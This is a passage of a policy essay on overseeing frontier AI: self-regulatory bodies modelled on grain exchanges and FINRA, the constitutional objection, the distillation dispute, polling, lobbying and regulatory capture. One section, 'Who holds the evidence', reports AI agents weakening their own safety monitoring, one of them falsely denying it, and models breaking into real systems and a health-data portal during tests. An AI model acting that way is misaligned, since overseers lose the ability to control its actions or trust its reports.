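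Thomas considers a proposal for Congress to make developers share liability for each other's disasters, but objects that the firms would negotiate rules among themselves in private, with no public say. Insurance might also help, but he doubts that insurers can cover a real catastrophe. The pool of private insurers offers nuclear plants policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. Insurers of computer systems also failed for decades to make their customers more careful.

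The clearing house could also measure its risk better than any AI body could. Trading in the pit set a price each day, so the clearing house knew every evening what each member owed. It also knew roughly how far the price of wheat could move before the next evening, so it could ask for a deposit of 8 cents a bushel. Nobody can put a daily price on the danger of a model. A deposit large enough for the worst case would be impossible to raise, and Thomas himself argues that some of the harms would be irreversible.

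The number of members also matters. Chicago had well over 1,500 members in 1902 and could expel one without anyone outside the exchange noticing. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen, and expelling any of the three companies now planning such a body would remove a third of its founders. A supervisor could, however, watch so few members closely, as the nuclear institute does. Thomas expects developers to want their rivals scrutinized, because a given rule will always burden some of them more than others. That may be true of rules that affect members unequally, but the Nasdaq dealers were rivals too, and they all profited from wide gaps between buying and selling prices and kept quiet.

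### The constitutional objection

A self-regulatory body with legal power raises a problem that a voluntary one avoids, because the US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to private parties. On 18 May 1936, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers agree on working hours with miners' representatives and impose them on smaller producers. Four years later, it upheld another coal law, under which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Courts have since applied roughly the same rule, that a private body may help the government regulate if the government makes the final decisions.

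In *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, asks whether an AI body could pass this test. In the abstract, which appeared in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts that government lacks the capacity to detect the risks of the most capable models or to judge developers' safeguards. That is the main reason for using a private body, but it also makes the legal test awkward, because if the government can't judge the safeguards, its approval of the body's decisions may be a formality.

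Recent cases show where a legal challenge might succeed. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law that let a private authority regulate horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could reject the authority's rules but not rewrite them. Congress gave the Commission that power within weeks. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. A private body that could ban an AI developer without government review would invite the same objection.

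Thomas's articles show how this limits the design. In April he wanted minor rules, such as updates to tests, to take effect immediately, as FINRA's do, so that the body could keep pace with the technology. In July he wrote that no rule could take effect without the supervisor's approval. If he was right in July, the body would lose some of the speed that was supposed to justify it, and FINRA's quick procedure may be open to challenge. He also wants a board that the president cannot dismiss, because the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the heads of independent agencies at will. But the more power the board has and the less anyone controls it, the easier it is for a developer to argue that its members are government officials whom the president should be able to remove.

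The companies' own standards authority would avoid this objection because it would have no government power. But competitors who agree to delay their products may be violating antitrust law, even if their reasons are good. Thomas suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to protect a voluntary agreement from antitrust claims until Congress acts.

### Critics and alternatives

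Gomez's cartel objection is about who can enter the industry. Thomas answers that frontier models already cost billions of dollars, so the cost of following safety rules would hardly keep anyone out. This answer is convincing for companies trying to build the largest models, but less convincing for a company like Cohere if customers come to treat the body's approval as a mark of quality, or if the threshold later falls.

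Graham Steele, who dealt with financial regulation as a senior Treasury official, sees a limited place for such bodies in AI, but only alongside a public regulator that takes the lead (*Financial Crises Teach Us*, 2026). The 2008 crisis helps show why. FINRA policed how brokers treated their customers, while the worst losses built up in mortgages and derivatives that it did not oversee. Thomas might accept much of this, since his body would deal only with catastrophic risks and would leave matters such as job losses and copyright to others. He and Steele disagree mainly over how much the government should do directly.

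Thomas concedes that Congress could let an ordinary agency collect fees from the industry, pay high salaries and write rules quickly, but he overstates his case in saying that it has never given a direct regulator these features. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks and sets its own pay scale, though it does not pay anyone $1 million and follows the ordinary procedure for making rules.

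The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which several private regulators would compete instead of one overseeing the whole industry. The government would set required results, such as a limit on how often a model gives useful help with a biological weapon in tests. It would license private firms to check that developers achieve them, and each developer would have to hire one. The firms would compete to find cheaper and better ways of checking. But developers would have a reason to hire the most lenient firm, so the government would have to be ready to withdraw licences.

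Thomas objects that the government could not tell which firms were lenient without running its own tests, and would end up doing the work twice. A defender could reply that the government need only repeat a sample of the tests, as tax authorities audit only some returns. Sampling works well against common failures, but a model that is dangerous once in a million conversations could easily pass both the original test and the repeat.

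Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, would make the system optional. A developer that joined a government-certified private governing body would be protected from some lawsuits. If the body let a member's safety lapse badly enough, the government could withdraw the certificate, and every member would lose the protection. Of all the plans, this one comes closest to exposing developers to one another's failures, as a clearing house did with grain traders.

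Thomas points out that Ball also wants small bodies for specialized uses, and a body with two or three members would exert little pressure on any of them. A minimum size would help. Another weakness is that protection from lawsuits attracts only companies that fear them, and a company cannot lose more than it owns. Ames, in the Chicago example, ran up a debt of $12,000 when he had $8,000 to lose. A developer whose model might cause damage far beyond the company's worth likewise has less reason than it should to seek that protection.

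## How AI companies make their case to the public

Most plans for overseeing frontier AI need an act of Congress, so their prospects depend partly on what voters think of the companies. In 2025 and 2026 developers told the public that AI would speed up science and medicine, that America had to stay ahead of China, and that they were more careful than others would be in their position. The Chicago exchange's claim about hedging became much more convincing after 1923, when outsiders could check it. The idea that outsiders should also be able to check AI companies' claims is an inference from one industry, but the exchange and the AI companies both stood to gain if the public believed them.

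### Science, China and caution

A recent example of the scientific argument is Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), for which economists analysed 207,000 research sessions with the company's model, Claude, to study how scientists used it and how AI could speed up discovery. Usage figures show demand, much as trading volume did in Chicago, but not whether any result arrived sooner. Better evidence would come from outside researchers who compared laboratories with and without the tools, or from trials that followed patients. Heavy use with no rise in confirmed findings would count against the argument. Results are easiest to check in mathematics, because anyone can run a formal proof through a computer proof checker, but no such program exists for a cancer drug.

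Anthropic has also collected testimony from users. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, it invited Claude users to talk to an AI interviewer during one week in December 2025, and people in 159 countries did. An American freelancer credited Claude with the right diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones. A technical support specialist had lost a job because the employer wanted to use an AI system instead. Both people already used Claude, and their accounts don't show how common such experiences are.

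AI companies usually pair the argument about China with a request. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI warned that America would lose the race if Chinese developers could train on any data while American ones could not rely on fair use of copyrighted work. Independent measurements of the gap between the two countries' models would help to test this, as would evidence that a particular rule had slowed American developers down. The argument would be weaker if the gap narrowed for reasons unrelated to American rules. Germany's ban on grain futures probably drove away less business than people once believed, which is a reason to treat such warnings with caution.

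Anthropic argues for caution partly by asking for rules. In June 2026 it said it had proposed compulsory independent testing of frontier models and government power to block or recall dangerous ones. A company that asks for limits on itself is harder to accuse of self-interest, as were the biologists who suspended their own experiments in 1974, although the limits may hurt its smaller rivals more. *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum's testimony to a House subcommittee, describes the Forum, an association of AI developers, as an "industry-supported non-profit" that exists to advance safety and security.

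Such statements would be more convincing if an outside body ran the same tests on every developer's models and published the results, or if a company gave up a profitable release that its rivals went ahead with. Anthropic's decision to drop a safety guarantee because competitors were moving faster makes such statements less convincing, since it suggests that competition may prevent even a sincerely cautious developer from acting cautiously.

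### The distillation charge

AI's closest equivalent to a bucket shop is a developer that trains its models on a competitor's answers, a technique called distillation. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Once they had an expensive answer, they could reuse it as often as they liked. The example comes from AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

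In February 2026 three American developers described large-scale copying of this kind. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Lawfare reported that Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

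The White House repeated the accusation in April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, added that distillation can remove the guardrails that keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, welcomed the move and called such attacks "a serious national security threat" in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*.

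In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation (2026). They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. They alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) since at least late 2024, partly through "transfer stations", proxies that hide where a request comes from. The agencies accepted that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique", but called the campaigns the core of these companies' development strategy. They also wrote that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training left out the cost of data it had obtained this way.

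Replies to the accusations have come mostly from Chinese diplomats. The Chinese embassy called the April charge "pure slander", according to a PC Gamer headline, and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", TechRadar reported. An embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

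In July, Chinese officials gave their American counterparts a more substantial answer. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Distillation is not illegal, and developers elsewhere also use it. One American official thought it was the main reason Chinese models had caught up so far. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

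Researchers could narrow this disagreement by training the same model with and without the American answers and measuring the difference. But the records they would need are split between the American companies, which hold the logs of who asked what, and the Chinese companies, which hold the training data. The Reuters documents show that the practice is common in China, but not how much of any model's ability came from it.

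### Where the comparison with bucket shops breaks down

The Chicago exchange and the American developers each sold a stream of information under a contract that limited its use, and each accused outsiders of getting it by deception. As the exchange did in *Christie*, the developers can present themselves as owners whose property somebody is taking, and leave aside whether their business is good for the public.

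The Board made its customers promise not to use its prices for betting. OpenAI's terms instead restrict using its output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Chancellor Tuley suspected that the Board was really fighting competition, and that suspicion fits the AI companies' terms better than it fitted the Board's.

A bucket shop profited from its customers' losses, whereas DeepSeek gives its users a working model and does not profit when the answer is wrong. Cutting off a bucket shop's ticker put it out of business, but a distilled model keeps working after its maker loses access to the original. The Chicago Board of Trade could sue a Kansas City company in an American court, while a developer in San Francisco has much less leverage over a company in Hangzhou.

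The developers also have a problem with what the Eighth Circuit called clean hands, because they trained their models on other people's work without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, although the judge had ruled that training on books was fair use. That history does not excuse fraudulent accounts, but it makes it harder to tell the public that the dispute is between honest producers and thieves.

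The dispute over distillation overlaps with one over openly released models. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Critics object that nobody can recall a released model and that users can train away its refusals to give dangerous help. Supporters answer that small companies can use these models without depending on a foreign supplier and that researchers can study them directly.

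Both sides have a point, but the dispute over open models does not divide Americans from Chinese, since OpenAI published the weights of two models in August 2025. Open models also reverse the comparison with bucket shops in one respect, because bucket shops hid their books, while outsiders can examine an openly released model more easily than Claude or GPT. Companies that sell access to closed models lose customers to free ones, so their warnings about open models need the same kind of checking as the exchange's complaints about bucket shops. Evidence that people had done more harm with open models than with closed ones of similar ability would support the warnings.

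The agencies' remedy may also reduce trust in American companies. The agencies suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. An ordinary customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to find out.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Few Americans trust AI companies to make the rules for AI. Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling firm YouGov to survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025. Anthropic weighted the results to match the population and reports a margin of error of 0.6 points. In the survey, 71 percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, compared with 20 percent who trusted the federal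 government and 43 percent who trusted independent experts.

Anthropic paid for the survey and chose the questions, and the answers suit its policy proposals, but the figure on trust is hardly flattering to the company. Support for government "involvement" is also vague. Majorities favored more than a minimal government role in only two of the eight areas listed, privacy and child safety. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 percent of respondents picked legal liability for companies, 44 percent putting safety ahead of growth, and 29 percent independent watchdogs with real power.

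These answers suggest that a standards authority run by three developers would begin with little public trust and that independent governors would help it, though people might trust a supervised body more than the firms that fund it. Heavy users of AI trusted the companies more than other people did, yet 74 percent of them wanted government involvement.

A survey that Anthropic published in October 2026 compared the public's expectations with those of the company's own staff. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found large differences:

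| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |
| Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The growth figures come from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's own economic model. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary, reports these figures and the survey's design. Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in panel in August and asked half of them about 2027 instead of 2030. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees itself and did not weight their answers. Between 12 and 21 percent of the public chose "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers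 left these answers out. Including them lowers the 39 percent to between 31 and 34 percent. A repeat in September gave 44 percent, also without the "don't know" answers.

Staff may know more than the public about what is coming, or they may be too close to it and have too much money at stake to judge it well. The survey cannot show which is true. In both groups, though, the people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. If the companies persuaded the public that their staff were right about what AI will be able to do, they might also persuade it to expect fewer jobs. Job loss was already the most common fear in the YouGov survey, at 64 percent. The grain exchanges did not have this problem, because a farmer who came to believe in hedging had no new reason to fear it.

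The public's favourite hope for AI is in medicine, and 48 percent of the YouGov sample put curing diseases among their top three. People are warier about AI in their own treatment. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults for the Pew Research Center, in which 60 percent were uncomfortable with AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment and 30 percent were comfortable. Respondents were split on whether AI would improve or worsen patients' outcomes.

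Use of large language models has grown anyway. In a May poll reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 65 percent of American adults had used one in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025. In the same poll, 69 percent expected AI to weaken bonds between people, and 64 percent thought it would undermine people's sense of purpose. The question about purpose apparently offered only two statements, which probably made opinion look firmer than it is. Bucket shops similarly had plenty of customers at a time when many people wanted them closed.

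### Who holds the evidence

The Grain Futures Administration could test the exchanges' claims because it required their members to report large positions, despite objections, and it later published market totals. By contrast, most public knowledge of how AI models misbehave comes from the developers themselves.

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Fortune reported in October that most dated from May or June (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*). A few days later, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

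In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026).

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error left the tests connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real,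 but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and the Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Outsiders can check some of this. An organization that a model broke into has its own logs, and British government testers reported a separate incident with a Claude model. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 19 is the full number or how many tasks its agents completed without trouble, and a count of failures means little without the number of attempts. Checking Anthropic's finding about concealment would require the models' records, which Anthropic holds. In 1921 the Board's lobbyist could swear that nobody had the totals for grain trading, but AI developers are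 in a better position to compile theirs.

Voluntary disclosure also makes an honest company look worse than a silent one, as may have happened to chemical firms that reported their emissions more fully. The number of incidents a developer publishes is therefore a poor measure of its caution. Outside lists do not solve the problem if they depend on the same reports. The OECD's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic Theft of AI Models* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, has a summary labeled as AI-generated. It states as fact that the Chinese firms' distillation was theft and violated intellectual property rights, whereas the American agencies wrote in their own summary that the companies had violated terms of use.

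Since January 2026, California has required AI companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). These laws are the closest equivalent to the grain reports of 1923, but they cover only serious incidents. The GFA's records also covered ordinary trading, which is how it learned that small speculators were carrying hedgers' risk.

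### When a system works and people still object

Abiri argues that even if the missing evidence arrived and showed that the models were safe and useful, it would not settle whether people accept the companies' power. Alignment, the technical effort to make a system pursue the right goals and behave safely, leaves open who had the right to choose those goals. For example, a model might handle benefit claims more accurately than the clerks it replaced, but a claimant it turns down may still want to know who wrote the rules, what the reasons were and where to appeal.

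Abiri thinks that companies can fix only part of this themselves. Meta created an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its decisions on what people may post. A fair procedure can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it does not justify Meta having the power to make them. Published rules and professional reviewers raise acceptance somewhat. In experiments in China, people were more likely to see a policy as legitimate when shown evidence that it followed legal forms, even when the policy was online censorship, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. Abiri warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which companies exploit this effect by publishing rules that do not constrain them. The White House Accord would be open to the same criticism if its auditors could not change what a company did.

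The alternative is for public bodies to write the important rules, explain them in terms ordinary people can follow and guarantee impartial review of decisions. Abiri's examples include a public "constitution" for a model, which citizens would help draft and could later amend. The public could still write bad rules, and Abiri accepts that performance matters too.

The history of futures supports this argument only in part. Congress wrote the conditions for approved exchanges after public hearings, and farmers' cooperatives won a right to join. But most people who now accept wheat futures have never seen an exchange's rulebook, and they seem to accept the market because it is familiar and does not trouble them. An experiment could test Abiri's claim by describing the same AI model to different people and varying only who had written its rules. Thaler's survey experiments on organizations come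 closest to this, and in those a familiar category counted for more than an authority's approval.

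## Who could capture an AI oversight body

Abiri wants public bodies to write the most important rules for AI, but a public body can end up serving somebody other than the public. The developers it oversees might come to control it, which is what people usually mean by regulatory capture. The largest developers might use its rules to hold back smaller ones. Or the government of the day might use it to help its friends and punish its critics.

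Developers could capture the body without bribing anyone, because it would have perhaps a dozen members and would get its money, technical staff and most of its information from the companies it inspects. An inspector who hopes to work for a developer, and who knows only what that developer has told him about a model's training, may come to see the risks as the developer does. Companies could also shape the body's powers before it opens, as the Chicago Board of Trade's leaders did when they got Congress to amend the 1921 futures bill.

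Large developers could use fixed compliance costs to hold back small ones. Suppose testing, audits and paperwork cost each developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and half of revenue for one that takes in $40 million. Even if every rule were sensible, the rules together would give large developers what Stigler called control over entry.

Politicians would control an oversight body through appointments and the discretion its officials have. An official who can delay a model's release can ask the company for something in exchange for approval. The request might have nothing to do with safety, but a company whose product loses value every week it waits has a strong reason to agree.

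### Lobbying, elections and staff

American companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, gives these figures for the first half of 2026:

| | Federal lobbying | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million | about the same as in previous years |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | about the same as in previous years |
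| Anthropic | $3.53 million | nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | nearly doubled |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying than the chip maker Nvidia in the second quarter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Meta, Google and Microsoft also lobby about many things besides AI, so their totals are a weaker measure of spending on AI policy than Anthropic's. All these companies spend little on lobbying compared with their other costs. The money Anthropic spent on lobbying in six months would pay three or four of the engineers Thomas wants a regulator to hire.

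Election spending was much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million given before the November 2026 elections by developers including OpenAI and Anthropic, and by individuals such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The money went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors. The Center, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, thinks the donors copied the cryptocurrency industry.

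The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and from investors in OpenAI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes such groups as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Their main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. He lost in June and said afterwards that the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

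The groups then became more cautious, which Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes to a backlash in both parties. By late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says broke disclosure rules. The network did not answer The Intercept's request for comment. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November.

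This evidence shows what some companies want, but it is much weaker evidence that they get it. Bores might have lost anyway, although legislators elsewhere who were considering sponsoring an AI bill will have noticed what happened to him. The money also came from companies that disagreed with each other. Public First, which has received money from Anthropic, favours regulation and called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." By the definition Hellman and colleagues used in 2000, all of this is influence rather than state capture, because nobody has shown that anyone took a bribe.

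People have moved between the industry and government. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the Commerce Department's AI testing office under President Biden, joined Anthropic in 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had been an executive at Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. Sriram Krishnan left the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. David Sacks was a venture capitalist before he became President Trump's AI adviser. None of these moves proves that anyone did a favour for an employer. A government that hired nobody from the industry would also have trouble judging AI models.

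Some plans would make such exchanges routine. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a summary of Thomas's April proposal, suggests that developers lend research and safety staff to the committees that write audit rules. It responds to the worry about capture by arguing that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a self-regulatory body would replace this with a formal, public process. That is optimistic, because the Chicago exchange kept lobbying Congress after it came under federal supervision, and AI developers could also use both routes.

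### Amodei's plan and Sacks's charge

In October 2025, Sacks first accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post prompted the accusation, called it "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

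The argument became more concrete on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for federal legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listed five elements:

- compulsory risk assessments
- outside testing and audits
- evaluators who work inside developers with the same access as employees
- speed limits to stop AI models from improving their successors without enough human control
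- measures to slow the most advanced development

VandeHei and Allen (2026) add in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and that the government could block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may outgrow human understanding.

Sacks replied that the plan was obvious regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, and he thought the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build. He had made a related complaint in October about a bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and that Sacks expected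 it to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

He has a good point about the threshold. Thomas's is ten times higher, and any fixed threshold reaches more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of computing halved every two years, a training run that costs $40 million now would cost $5 million in six years, and far more companies could afford one. But this is a reason to let a supervisor raise the threshold, or to add a test of revenue or capability, not to leave the largest developers alone. Advocates of regulation also point out that small models can be dangerous, especially ones that anybody can download and alter.

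The fixed-cost argument does not apply to the waiting period, whose effect would depend on how Congress wrote it. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another. If both have to wait 75 days with each new generation of models, the gap stays at six months. If only the developer with the most advanced model has to wait, its rival gains 75 days each time. The first version would protect a leader such as Anthropic, while the second would shorten its lead.

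Other parts of the plan are hard to explain as a bid for a friendly regulator. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei opposing broad preemption of state AI laws and saying that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted to write its own rules would normally ask for both preemption and protection from lawsuits. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic also delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks, though this is weaker evidence than a binding delay because the company could end it at any time.

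*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) focuses on Amodei's position more than his motives. Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and it was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a market of $30 trillion. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern might be genuine but still doesn't want the industry to police itself. Amodei's plan partly meets this objection, because the government would have the power to block a model. But Amodei also argues that a careful company can pull its rivals towards safer practices more strongly if it is ahead of them. This gives Anthropic a principled reason to want to lead, but a company that cared only about profit would want to lead too, so outsiders can't learn much about Anthropic's motives from that goal. Historians could compare the Chicago exchange's private aims with its public statements only because its letters survived.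 Nobody has equivalent records for an AI company, so for now the wording of the bills is better evidence than anyone's apparent sincerity.

### The antitrust suit

Sacks accuses the large developers of using the government against competitors. Four subscribers to AI services accuse them of colluding without the government, and in September 2026 sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying customers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes their case. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favourably that day. The plaintiffs claim that this was an agreement to progress more slowly than the companies would under competition, and that it leaves subscribers with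 worse products for their money. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described the pressure "not to unilaterally slow" their work.

The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing on restraint among themselves, which they call a "shortcut". They would not object if each company slowed down by itself, or if the companies asked Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. On this view, Amodei's legislative plan is lawful and the September exchange was not.

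The suit's weak point is its claim that the companies made an agreement at all. Four executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily promised each other anything, and companies may lawfully follow one another's lead. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." The companies can argue that he would not have asked for permission if he thought they already had a deal. The plaintiffs can point to Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin. None of the four companies had commented when the Associated Press first reported the suit.

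Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies off the antitrust laws. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Sacks advised going ahead without anyone's permission, according to Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*. That would suit a company willing to slow down alone, but not one that would slow down only if its rivals did, and companies that followed the advice together would risk another lawsuit. A supervised body could reduce this legal risk, because a federal agency would approve the delay in public, but the companies would still be meeting with each other and some of them might gain from the delay.

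### The government as captor

How much influence companies would have over a future regulator is partly guesswork, but the federal government has already restricted models without one, as it did with Anthropic's and OpenAI's in June. The Cato Institute (2026) argued in July that developers now faced retaliation if they declined supposedly voluntary tests. It considered this worse than formal licensing because the process was opaque and companies had almost no way to dispute a decision.

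Cato mentions a second tool, designating a company a supply chain risk. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had applied that label to Anthropic after the company refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The label was meant for untrustworthy suppliers, but the dispute was about what the military could do with a model.

The June restrictions are harder to judge. The government may have had good security reasons, since Anthropic itself had decided in April that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release. But the government published no standard that the models had failed, so outsiders could not tell whether the restrictions were a security measure or a punishment. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the president's own allies disagreed about limits on access, and that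 Sacks warned such limits could undercut the administration's strategy for staying ahead of China.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is a different kind of example. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reported that the agency was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. According to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026), Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

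Those reports don't show a political motive. Both companies had disclosed that their models broke into other people's systems, and a consumer agency can reasonably ask about that. But the president can now dismiss the officials who decide on such investigations, and a vindictive investigation might begin with the same subpoena as a fair one. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* explains that *Trump v. Slaughter* arose from the March 2025 dismissal of an FTC commissioner, and that the justices overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials.

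TechRadar's *The Trump White House is ready to regulate AI* raises the concern that officials who review models before release could look for answers that contradict the administration's policies. This is speculation, although Kratsios had already described being "ideologically neutral" as a guardrail for models. If an agency has to approve models as neutral, someone there has to decide what neutral means.

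#### Gadinis's alternative

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Stavros Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, concludes from *Slaughter* that each of three proposed AI overseers would ultimately answer to an official whom the president can fire. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet agency, Senator John Thune wants an office that can block releases, and the Treasury wants a FINRA for AI. Shortly before the article appeared, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

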